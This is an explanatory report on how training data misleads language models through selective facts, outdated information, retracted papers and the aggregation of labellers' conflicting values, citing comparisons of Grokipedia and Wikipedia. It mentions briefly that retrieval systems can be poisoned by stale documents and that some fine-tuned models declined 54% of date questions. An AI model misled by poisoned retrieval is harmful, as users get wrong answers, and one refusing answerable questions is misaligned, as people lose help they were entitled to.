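In June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, said on X that a coming version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors. xAI would then retrain on the result. He said models trained on uncorrected data contained far too much garbage. He also asked X users to send him "divisive facts" for training, meaning ones that were politically incorrect but true. Critics such as the psychologist Gary Marcus compared the plan to Orwell's *1984* and accused Musk of rewriting history to suit his own opinions. It is unclear how much of the plan xAI has carried out.

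A corpus built from journals and newspapers certainly has gaps, and adding missing information is a sensible response to selection. Musk's appeal for divisive facts was a poor way to fill those gaps. Even if every reply was accurate, people were choosing from a vast number of true facts, and he had told them which kind to choose.

On 27 October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. Espinosa Wang (2026) reports in *Musk declara guerra à Wikipédia e lança rival baseada em IA* that Musk wanted to eliminate propaganda and produce something more objective than Wikipedia, which he says left-wing activists have captured. Adair (2026) writes in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that, according to Musk, programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete".

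Others share Musk's complaint about Wikipedia. JNS's *Wikipedia GOP entry states aligned with ‘global far-right’ as critics allege bias* describes a June 2026 argument about its articles on the two main US parties. The Republican article mentioned the influence of white nationalist beliefs on some factions, while the Democratic article mentioned growing scepticism of Israel's government. Victoria Coates of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that Wikipedia generalised about Republicans and left out antisemitism among Democrats. She was objecting largely to the choice of facts, so checking each sentence against its source would not answer her. Readers could at least see that editors disagreed, because the sentence about Republicans carried a notice that its neutrality was disputed and the discussion was public.

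Grokipedia offers less of this. Readers can suggest corrections, but Grok decides whether to accept them, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) found that Grok was also making most of the suggestions. In August, DiResta and Robertson's *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (2026) reported that the reviews had stopped. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that 13,002 human suggestions were then waiting. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta accuses Grokipedia's makers of setting up a competitor with its own definition of "what counts as a fact".

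### Grokipedia compared with Wikipedia

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles within days of the site's launch and found that 56% carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. The other articles differed more from their Wikipedia counterparts, and 11.7% of them cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors blacklist, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia as a whole cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times. Wikipedia's blacklist is an awkward standard for judging a rival, and Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, a business connected with Wikipedia. But outside ratings of news sites also favoured Wikipedia, with 27.4% of its citations going to sites rated in the higher range, compared with 21.3% of Grokipedia's.

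Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, examined the political lean of the news outlets each encyclopedia cites. They matched 17,790 of the most-edited Wikipedia articles with Grokipedia's versions, scored each cited outlet from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and averaged the scores for each article. The averages barely moved in articles Grok had changed little, but tended to move right in those it had rewritten heavily, most of all on religion, history, languages and business. The heavily rewritten articles still cited mainly left-leaning outlets. Piacente (2026), in *Grokipedia, la “Wikipedia” de Musk, privilegia contenidos de derecha, según un estudio*, reports that the published version of the study classed 66% of articles as heavily rewritten.

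Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, judged the text itself. Four language models rated 1,394 pairs of articles about government members from many countries, on a scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. These are the shares that each model called neutral:

| Model acting as judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% |
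| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% |

The models' estimates of bias varied enormously, but all four models, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. Both encyclopedias' articles flattered politicians more often than they disparaged them. Grokipedia's were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and more critical of those from socially liberal ones, while Wikipedia's were somewhat more favourable to supporters of gay rights and immigration. Differences in party ideology accounted for 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's. The prompt's definition of neutrality came from Wikipedia, so Vlahos and colleagues removed it for 100 pairs, and 86% of the ratings stayed the same. They have not yet compared the models' ratings with those of human readers.

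The most recent comparison suggests that Grokipedia exaggerates political differences rather than simply favouring the right. Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of 1,614 US politicians. Grokipedia's version read as if it had a more conservative author for nine in ten Republicans, but only about half the Democrats. Among the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, more conservative politicians had biographies that read as more conservative, and this trend was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The most liberal politicians' biographies therefore read as further left on Grokipedia. Posztos also found no extra bias towards Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money. These results are hard to reconcile fully with the harsher treatment of social liberals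 that Vlahos's team found, although the two studies used different politicians and measured different things.

None of these comparisons directly measures selection. Yasseri and Mohammadi acknowledge that their method can't detect omissions, and an article's tone or sources can change while the facts in it stay the same. A better test would be to list the facts in both versions of an article, confirm which are true, and check whether the true facts missing from each version would help the same side.

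Adair, the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, informally compared the Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles about himself. He found that Wikipedia's 700-word article has no errors, but dwells on trivial events, underplays larger ones and contains no criticism of his work. Grokipedia's has 5,600 words and at least 32 errors, yet he thinks that Grokipedia often adds context that Wikipedia lacks. A filter for false statements would flag nothing in the Wikipedia article, even though Adair thinks it gives the wrong impression of his career.

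### Remedies and how well they work

Several research teams have tried to detect omissions automatically. *Beware of deception* (2023) defines a half-truth as a partly true statement that intentionally omits details that would significantly change its meaning, and describes a system that tries to detect half-truths and edit them into honest statements. *SEPSIS* (2023) checks whether a statement leaves out who, what, when, where or why. This test is easy to apply, but a missing "where" is often harmless. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts omissions in English and Chinese news into eight types, such as leaving out comparative figures or the views of people affected.

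These systems work best when a fuller account exists. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) builds its test from news previews, and the full article shows what each preview left out. For the Budget Office estimate, a program could compare each news story with the original report and flag those that mention jobs but not poverty. But if a newspaper ignores a subject altogether, there may be nothing to compare. A developer also needs to know whether a model trained on the corrected text is less slanted, and good scores on news previews wouldn't show that.

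Another remedy is to fetch evidence against whatever a text claims. The best results so far are for people using search tools. In 2025 Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky reported 21 studies in which people tended to type narrow questions that matched what they already believed, such as asking about the risks of caffeine instead of its effects in general. People revised their beliefs more when the search engine or chatbot was changed to return broader results. Prompting them to search more broadly themselves worked less well. A developer could do the same for training text by adding the Budget Office's poverty estimate next to a quotation of its job-loss estimate. But a system can't retrieve counter-evidence that nobody published, and one that always looks for some will give weak objections too much space.

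Sampling across outlooks has a similar weakness, because it removes the slant but loses the information about which side had more evidence. If advocates on each side can find three of the ten studies that support their view, a reader learns only that between three and seven of the studies support the hypothesis. By symmetry, that is as likely if the hypothesis is false as if it is true, so the odds stay even. If six of the ten studies supported it, a reader who knew the count would put the probability at 69%. Sampling across outlooks works better for collecting facts than for weighing them, since a left-leaning and a right-leaning report on the $15 minimum wage will probably together contain both of the Budget Office's numbers.

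Recording what was left out addresses the problem more directly, and it has had measurable success in science. A journal accepts a registered report based on the study's plan, before anyone knows the results. In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Some of that gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but it is too large to ignore.

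Training data could include similar information. A record might state that an author cited three of ten available studies, or that a campaign group's article gave the job losses but omitted the poverty estimate. LawZero's explainer could propose "the author picked only favourable studies" as a hidden statement when this isn't clear from the text. Developers could also publish what their filters removed and the kinds of source it came from. Grokipedia already does part of this. Triedman and Mantzarlis found a public log of Grok's changes on articles it had openly adapted from Wikipedia, but not on the others, which Grok had usually changed more.

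### Fair summary and misleading selection

Someone may object that every writer has to leave facts out, since a text that included everything would be useless. For example, the Budget Office's report covers effects on Medicaid and food assistance that no headline mentioned. If all writers must select facts, calling some selections misleading might seem like just a way to complain about the other side.

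But some omissions affect the reader's conclusion more than others. A summary is fair, for a given question, if a reader who relied on it would not change her answer much after seeing what it left out. A reader told that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate 1.4 million jobs would not be very surprised to learn that the office also forecast higher spending on unemployment benefits. But if she was trying to decide whether the bill would help poor families, learning that it would lift 0.9 million people out of poverty might change her mind.

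Whether an omission misleads depends partly on the question being answered. "The office expects 1.4 million fewer jobs" is a fair answer to a question about employment, but it would mislead someone who asks whether Congress should pass the bill. The writer's intention matters less, at least for training data, because a model learns the same thing from a careless omission as from a deliberate one. Cuts that an editor makes for space should sometimes hurt one side and sometimes the other, so if nearly all the cuts across many texts help the same side, space is probably not the reason.

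The result of this test depends on the reader's values, since a voter who cares only about jobs would not change her mind on hearing about poverty. A developer therefore needs to apply it for readers with different priorities. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, notes that an AI system can deceive people using only true facts, and he counts omitting key information or perspectives as manipulation. Under his own test, equal approval, people on each side judge whether an answer fairly includes their view. They would quickly notice if one of their own arguments were missing, but they could all approve an answer that leaves out a study none of them has heard of.

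## Facts that change over time

Statements that were true when written can also mislead later. "The federal minimum wage is $5.15" was correct from September 1997 until July 2007, and web pages from those years still give that figure. Adding a date fixes only some old claims, so a developer has to know what has changed since a page was written before deciding what to do with it.

### Four kinds of change

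| What changes | Example | What the training record needs |
|---|---|---|
| The world | The federal minimum wage rose from $6.55 to $7.25 in July 2009 | A start date and an end date |
| Knowledge | Doctors stopped blaming most stomach ulcers on stress | A correction attached to the old claim |
| A definition | Astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006 | The definition the writer was using |
| The argument around a claim | Barack Obama's birthplace became controversial when he ran for president | A dated note of who disputes the claim, and on what evidence |

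A statement about something that changes over time stays true if it includes the date it applies to. "On 1 January 2005 the federal minimum wage was $5.15" will stay true however often Congress raises the wage. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a fact as a list of values, each correct from a start date up to an end date. The values never contradict one another because they cover different periods.

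Adding a date doesn't correct a claim that was always wrong. "In 1980, stress caused most stomach ulcers" is as false as the undated version, because bacteria were causing them in 1980 too. It would be accurate to say that most doctors believed this in 1980, but a patient still needs to know that the belief was wrong.

Pluto stopped being classed as a planet in August 2006, although Pluto itself had not changed. The International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that requires a body to have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, and Pluto hasn't. The date of a text helps here only by hinting at which definition the writer had in mind. Redefinitions can also change statistics. In 2017 American heart specialists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, which raised the share of US adults counted as having the condition from about 32% to 46% without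 any change in their blood pressure.

Political disputes can start or stop without any new evidence. Tobacco companies publicly denied for decades that smoking causes lung cancer, and hardly anyone denies it now. The developer should keep classifying such a claim by the evidence and separately record who said what about it and when. A dispute prompted by newly published evidence needs different treatment because it may end in a correction. The developer can usually tell the two cases apart by asking what new observation prompted the dispute, though partisans will often say they have one.

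### Why a model may give an old answer

Suppose one governor served for eight years and her successor has been in office for one. Each year people publish 1,000 new web pages that name the current governor without giving a date. A model trained on all 9,000 pages minimises its loss by giving the former governor a probability of 8/9. Most sentences are undated. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) found that only about 3.9% of the sentences in a collection of news articles mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018.

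Developers usually announce a cutoff, the date when they stopped collecting training data. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed in *Dated Data* that a model's effective cutoff can be years earlier. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured which month's versions each model predicted best. The training data for one model, RedPajamas, included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model predicted the versions from mid-2019 best.

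In one training dataset, more than 80% of the Wikipedia articles were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose 2023 releases still contain article versions dating back to 2016. Deduplication had missed many of these copies, including some that differed only in spacing. Deduplication can also move a model's effective cutoff, the date its knowledge best matches, further back. Another dataset, the Pile, repeats its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times by design, and a model trained on it, Pythia, matched that month closely. A second version of Pythia, trained on a deduplicated Pile, matched an earlier date.

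A model may have learned the newer fact and still answer with the older one. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) assembled 20,148 questions that each had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers were most accurate for 2019. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the 2022 answers to 5,000 of the questions, choosing ones it already had some chance of getting right. When they tested it on questions from other Wikipedia pages, its score for 2022 rose by up to a relative 62%, although the prompts didn't mention a year. Fine-tuning towards 2010 instead raised its score for that year to as much as 2.8 times the original. So some of the model's errors came from producing the wrong one of several answers it had stored.

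Recent models show the same tendency. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested models on 18 recurring facts, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. Models with only pretraining gave the answer current at their cutoff 4% of the time, a real but older answer 81% of the time, and an invented one otherwise. After fine-tuning, models declined to answer 54% of the prompts and gave the current answer to 25%. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models did worst on French trivia about the years since 2000. One suggested explanation is that encyclopedias and educational websites keep repeating older facts. The drop in accuracy was smaller for several of the larger models, so the leading ones may do better.

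Asking a model for its training cutoff doesn't help much. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes models that give a date that is too early and also invent events from long after their training ended.

### Dates in databases and in training text

Wikidata, the public database that accompanies Wikipedia, already stores facts in a form that copes with change. Its editors can attach a start time and an end time to any statement, and they give each statement one of three ranks. "Normal" is the default. "Preferred" marks the best current value. "Deprecated" marks a statement that editors know to be wrong but keep on file, ideally with the reason, so that nobody adds it again in good faith. A simple query returns the preferred statements, or the normal ones if there are none, and never the deprecated ones. In this format the federal minimum wage would look like this:

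| Value | Start time | End time | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.15 | 1 September 1997 | 23 July 2007 | Normal |
| $5.85 | 24 July 2007 | 23 July 2008 | Normal |
| $6.55 | 24 July 2008 | 23 July 2009 | Normal |
| $7.25 | 24 July 2009 | None | Preferred |
| $9.00 | None | None | Deprecated: never the federal rate |

The $5.15 rate keeps its normal rank because it was correct in its time. The ranks therefore distinguish a change in the world from a correction, if editors use them properly and fill in the dates. When Dhingra and colleagues built a test of 50,310 questions from Wikidata, they had to assume that any fact without a start date had been true throughout the period the test covered.

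"Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases" describes an experiment in adding dates to training text. The researchers took a million news articles from each year, hid names and dates in the sentences, and trained T5 models to fill the gaps. One model was given only the sentence, while another was also given the year of publication in front of it, as in "year: 2014". Adding the year means that "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for Real Madrid" and "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for Juventus" are no longer conflicting ways to complete the same text, because each now starts with a different year.

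The gains were small. On questions about 2010 to 2018, the years it had trained on, the dated model scored 29.6 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 28.1 for the undated one. On questions about 2019 and 2020, the dated model scored 22.2 and the undated one 19.8. Neither model could predict changes that happened after its training, and the dated one did better mainly on facts that had stayed the same. When asked who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2019, the undated model answered Janet Yellen, who had left the year before, and the dated one correctly answered Jerome Powell.

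Dates greatly reduced the training needed to update the model. When the team added an equal mix of 2019 news and older articles, the model trained with dates needed 10,000 further steps to match one retrained from scratch for 300,000. The model trained without dates also learned the 2019 facts but got worse on earlier years.

A publication date is only a rough guide to when a sentence is true. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives the example of the Tokyo Olympics. In 2019 the organisers planned to hold them in 2020, but they took place in 2021. A good record of the plan needs two dates, one for when the plan was in place and one for the event.

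*TiMoE* (2025) trains separate parts of a model on text from different periods. For a question about 2016, for example, the system switches off every part trained on later text. It answered questions about a particular time about 3% better than ordinary models of similar size, mostly by giving fewer outdated and irrelevant answers.

### Continuing the pretraining

Retraining a large model from scratch each time the world changes is expensive, so developers would like to keep training the old one. The danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new text damages what the model learned from older text. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, tested this on 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024. The procedure was roughly as follows:

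1. Train a model on the first month.
2. For each later month, continue training the same model on a fixed number of tokens. Take a share α of them from the new month and spread the rest evenly over all earlier months. Reusing old text like this is called replay.
3. Test each month's model on every month, past and present.

The table compares 3-billion-parameter models with one trained from scratch on text from every month. The figures are differences in average loss per token, so lower is better and zero means a model does as well as the one trained from scratch.

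| Training | Older months | Newest month | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 440 billion |
| Half new text, half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 440 billion |
| Equal amounts from every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 440 billion |
| Half replay, with smaller learning steps over time | −0.002 | 0.016 | 440 billion |
| Seven models retrained from scratch, about two years apart | −0.003 | 0.037 | 1.16 trillion |

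A model trained only on new text predicted the newest month best but forgot the most about older ones. Another was trained on half old text and half new, with a shrinking learning rate. On older months it nearly matched models retrained from scratch, and on the newest month it beat them, while using 2.6 times less computing.

The best mixture of old and new pages depends on the subject. Replaying old pages improved predictions of answers to mathematics questions and of the documentation for NumPy, a mature programming library. It worsened predictions of the documentation for PyTorch, a younger library, and of posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow, where old answers go out of date quickly. Li and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is an indirect test of whether they know current facts such as the minimum wage. Replay also brings back outdated facts, and the team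 proposes adding time stamps to the replayed pages as one improvement.

The researchers removed duplicates only within each month. If they had also removed them across months, they might have deleted an updated page because only one figure, such as the wage, had changed.

### Editing a fact or looking it up

Editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT try to change one fact inside a finished model. They find the layers that most affect the answer to a question like "Who is the governor of Ohio?" and adjust those layers' weights until the model gives the new name. This can work for a single fact, but a developer would need thousands of edits a year. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that when researchers made edits one after another under realistic conditions, the best method averaged 40.5% reliability and the others averaged 9.3%.

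The usual tests can miss the damage that editing does to a model. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tried five combinations of model and editing method. After 1,000 edits, three scored 21% to 28% on a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. The standard measure of edit success stayed perfect throughout, so a developer who checked only the edited facts would not have noticed the damage. In *UniEdit* (2025), the methods that held up best looked up stored edits when a question arrived. One of these, GRACE, barely helped when the question was phrased differently.

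*Specialists Learn Faster* (2026), which uses invented biographies with a year on every sentence, distinguishes overwriting an existing record from adding a new one. Overwriting is right for a false finding, but even a perfect overwrite would be wrong when a new governor takes office. That change needs a new dated record beside the old one, since people will still ask who was governor in 2015.

Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and supplies a current document with the question. For office-holders, prices and wages this is usually the best remedy, because somebody can update a web page in a minute. But the system has to recognise when a question depends on the date. "Is my employer allowed to pay me $7 an hour?" contains no word like "current", and *LLMLagBench* warns that models with search tools may miss such questions. The retrieved documents may also be old. *MINED* (2025) found that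 models that handle both images and text recalled facts less well when the prompt contained information from the wrong period, especially an earlier one. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) concerns outdated documents that override answers the model would otherwise have got right. A retrieval system should therefore compare the date of each document with the date the question is about.

### Whether models rely on retracted papers

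Journals retract papers for fraud, serious error, plagiarism and other reasons. A retraction removes the paper's support for a finding but does not prove the finding false, so a careful record would link the retraction notice to the paper and leave the finding open to other evidence. The notice is often a separate short document, and many later papers may keep repeating the result. Deleting the retracted paper from the training set would leave those repetitions in place.

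In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), Thelwall tested three models without web access on 161 retracted papers that had attracted unusual attention online. All had been retracted at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B classified 82% as not retracted, Gemma 3 84% and DeepSeek R1 88%. The models had learned something about retractions, since all three correctly identified the same 14, and chance would have produced about one such case at most. But the detailed reasons they gave for retractions were usually wrong.

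A model can't make up for this by judging the paper itself. When Thelwall asked the same models to look for clear errors in ordinary published articles, they flagged most of the articles as having them, and Gemma flagged at least 97% of the articles from every journal.

Chatbots that can search do better, though not reliably. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer et al., 2026) tested nine free tools in the summer of 2025 with five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are marketed for research, didn't do so for any paper. SciSpace also included retracted papers without a warning in its overviews of 8 of the 15 topics. Under the study's strict scoring, a reply that called a paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction counted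 as wrong.

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in fewer than two thirds of those. Naming the retracted paper was the right answer, so the only failure was not mentioning the retraction. DeepSeek-V3 used only one retracted paper, but this doesn't show that it handled retractions better, because it invented references in 82 answers.

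An author's reputation seems to affect how often models wrongly call a paper retracted. Thelwall's models made this mistake only 28 times in nearly 49,000 answers based on titles and abstracts. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, 21 chatbots made it for about 4.5% of unretracted papers by various authors, but for almost 18% of those by Joachim Boldt, an anaesthetist notorious for his many retractions.

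*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for systems that write or review science:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all papers cited as support).

Retractions are rare, so a system that ignored them might still score about 0.998. A developer would learn more by testing the system on topics where a retracted paper was influential.

### How long to trust an old fact

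Suppose a system last confirmed a fact t years ago, and facts of that type have a constant probability r of changing in any year. If nobody has checked since, the probability that the fact has stayed the same is

P = (1 − r)^t.

If we assume that 10% of claims go out of date each year, which might suit claims about who heads a company, the probability P that a claim is still true after three years is 0.9³, or about 73%. At 1% a year, it is about 97%. If a system should state a claim without qualification only when it is at least 95% sure, it can do so for about six months at the first rate and five years at the second. Doubt about the original record lowers these figures further. If a company page was only 90% likely to be right when written, the probability after three years is 0.9 × 0.73, or about 66%.

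The assumption of a constant rate can be badly wrong. Congress raised the federal minimum wage 22 times between 1938 and 2009, or about 0.31 times a year. The $7.25 rate has lasted 17 years, but using 0.31 as r would give it only a 0.2% chance of lasting that long. Congress often passes several increases at once and then does nothing for a decade. Other facts, such as the host of the next World Cup, change on a schedule. A rise in the federal minimum wage would also be national news, so a system that has searched recent news and found no report of one has good evidence that the old figure is still correct.

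Models can learn roughly which facts are likely to change. Dhingra and colleagues trained a model on dated text and asked it questions about years further and further into the future. Its confidence fell faster for answers that had changed before than for those that hadn't. In a test of only 86 handwritten questions, it was also less certain where a future NBA All-Star Game would take place than where the Space Needle would be. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to begin each answer with the year of its latest knowledge on the question, so the user can decide whether to check it.

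A true scientific finding doesn't become false with time, and a finding that has survived ten years of attempts to refute it deserves more confidence than it did when new.

### Values from other periods

Old text also contains old values. A model trained on it without dates could treat an 1850 editorial defending slavery as a current opinion, and even fine-tuning on outdated names can make a model's other answers more outdated. Adding the editorial's author and date records the fact that this person defended slavery in 1850. But the statement "Slavery was right in 1850" could mean either that many people accepted slavery then, which is a factual claim, or that their acceptance made it right, which almost no moral realist would agree with.

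*ProgressGym* (2024) treats changing values as something to learn from. It provides nine centuries of text, 18 language models based on historical text, and three tasks: tracking values as they change, predicting the next change, and managing the feedback when people and AI systems influence each other's values. The project responds to a fear that systems trained on today's values will entrench today's moral mistakes.

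Calling a change in values "progress" assumes that the later value corrects the earlier one, and sometimes there are good grounds for saying so. Defenders of American slavery falsely claimed that enslaved people were incapable of living freely. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, told an audience celebrating the Declaration of Independence that slavery violated its principles. He was pointing out an inconsistency in his listeners' professed values, which Weber thought a scientific critic could do. Someone who held no false beliefs, rejected the Declaration and still approved of slavery would be harder to answer. A moral realist would call that person mistaken, while an anti-realist would say that the person's values differ from ours and could condemn them just as strongly.

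Other changes look more like differences than corrections. Many Victorians thought a widow ought to wear black for about two years, but few people in Britain think so now. The custom faded without anyone proving the Victorians wrong.

Models trained only on text from before a fixed date could help trace such changes. Several exist, including ChronoGPT-Instruct and DatedGPT, which *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) includes in a benchmark for testing financial forecasts on past data. Text from earlier centuries, though, comes from the people who could write and publish. Much of the American South made it illegal to teach enslaved people to read, so a model trained on text from before 1850 would learn far more about the values of slaveholders than about those of the people they enslaved.

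Later values are not always better. Indiana passed the first American compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, many other states followed, and the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in 1927. A system extrapolating from American law at that point would have predicted more such laws, and states did pass more for some years.

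## How much weight to give a value judgement

Weighting sources by how often they are right makes sense only for claims that can turn out to be right or wrong. Dawid and Skene's loop would treat a minority's value judgements as mistakes. If the same 60 people outvoted the other 40 on whether each of fifty acts was acceptable, the loop would count a "yes" from one of the 40 as evidence for "no". But the 40 may not be mistaken, and no statute or payslip could show that they were.

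Copying matters less for value judgements than for factual claims. Six blogs that copy one report about a bill provide one piece of evidence, but six people who learned from the same priest that usury is wrong are still six people who hold that view. Someone who mistakenly thinks the federal minimum wage is $9 is a less credible source on wages, but her view on whether the wage is unjust still counts.

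A developer therefore needs a rule for combining the views of people who disagree even though none of them is mistaken. Social choice theory is the study of such rules. Anyone who trains one model on many people's preferences uses such a rule, even if they didn't deliberately choose it.

### What ordinary preference training does

Suppose 55% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A reward model learns only from pairs, so it sees these percentages:

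| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B has the highest average and gets the highest reward, although most people prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. If labellers compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores under the usual formula are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. Those scores imply that 63% of people prefer B to A, but only 45% do.

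Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this happens generally. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but that the reward model never sees, such as who the labeller is. With hidden context, unlimited data and equally frequent pairs, a reward model ranks answers by

Borda count of A = average, over the other answers, of P(a labeller prefers A).

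The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections in eighteenth-century France.

B is a defensible winner, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 45% of people rank A last. But B wins only because C is there. Without C, A would win by 55% to 45%, even though nobody thinks C is the best answer. In practice, labellers compare whatever answers the language model happened to write. People can also get the result they want by lying. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, the averages would be 55% for A, 50% for C and 45% for B, and A would win.

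Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are federal aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. Suppose reading about the grants costs 80% of users 1 point of benefit each and gives the other 20% a gain of 50. The average effect is

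0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 50 = +9.2,

but users vote four to one against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover such averages from comparisons alone. Asking people how strongly they feel would help here, though it would also give fanatics more influence.

Their results are more reassuring when labellers differ only through random noise that is the same for every answer, because training on comparisons then usually ranks answers by their average benefit. Ordinary preference training therefore handles careless mistakes fairly well, but lasting differences in values much less well.

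### Keeping the spread of labels

A developer can avoid a single verdict by keeping every labeller's opinion, as in Röttger's descriptive datasets, and training the model to predict what share of labellers hold each view. Siththaranjan and colleagues did something similar for reward models. Theirs gives each answer a mean score μ and a spread σ, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

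where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal distribution. A large spread suggests that labellers disagree about the answer.

To test this, they used a dataset in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They didn't tell the reward model which instruction applied. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined, which showed that the method could detect the mixture.

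They then tried scoring each answer by a very low point in its spread of scores, which penalises answers that some labellers would strongly dislike. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model rated the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time. A version of the new model with this cautious scoring did so 13.4% of the time, and was only two percentage points less accurate at judging helpfulness. But these labellers were following two sets of instructions rather than two moral outlooks. In politics, the same caution would probably favour bland, inoffensive answers.

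### Choosing a jury

A spread shows how many people disagree without showing who they are. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, wanted developers to decide openly whose judgement counts. They demonstrated their method on offensive online comments:

1. Train a model to predict how each individual labeller would rate any comment.
2. Let the developer allocate seats on a jury, for example six women and six men, split evenly between four ethnic groups.
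3. Draw labellers who fit those seats, predict their ratings and average them.
4. Repeat the draw many times and take the median of the averages.

Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries this way. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members implied by the original dataset and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier trained on combined labels.

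The result depends heavily on who is on the jury. Suppose 80% of low-paid workers and 30% of small employers would call a particular wage exploitative. A jury of eight workers and four employers would be 63% in favour of the word, compared with 47% for a jury of four workers and eight employers. A developer could therefore choose the jury to get the verdict she wanted. Majority voting has the same problem less visibly, because the result depends on who was recruited to label the data. The jurors are also only predictions, and the people they represent never see the comment.

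### Three aims for a model that respects disagreement

Gordon's method still produces a single verdict, which a moderator needs but a chatbot often doesn't. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three other aims. One of them, Overton pluralism, is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

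| Aim | Behaviour when a user asks whether the minimum wage is unjust | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents the range of reasonable views | Whether the answer covers the views people hold |
| Steerable pluralism | Answers as a libertarian or a socialist would, on request | Whether the answer matches what such people really think |
| Distributional pluralism | Says "yes" about as often as a chosen population does | How far the model's percentages are from a survey's |

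Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". They count an answer as correct if it can be conclusively verified or if an overwhelming majority accepts it. Both definitions let agreement substitute for evidence, which Weber warned against. A widely held false belief about the age of the Earth could qualify as reasonable. It would be safer to judge factual claims by evidence and use popularity only for value judgements.

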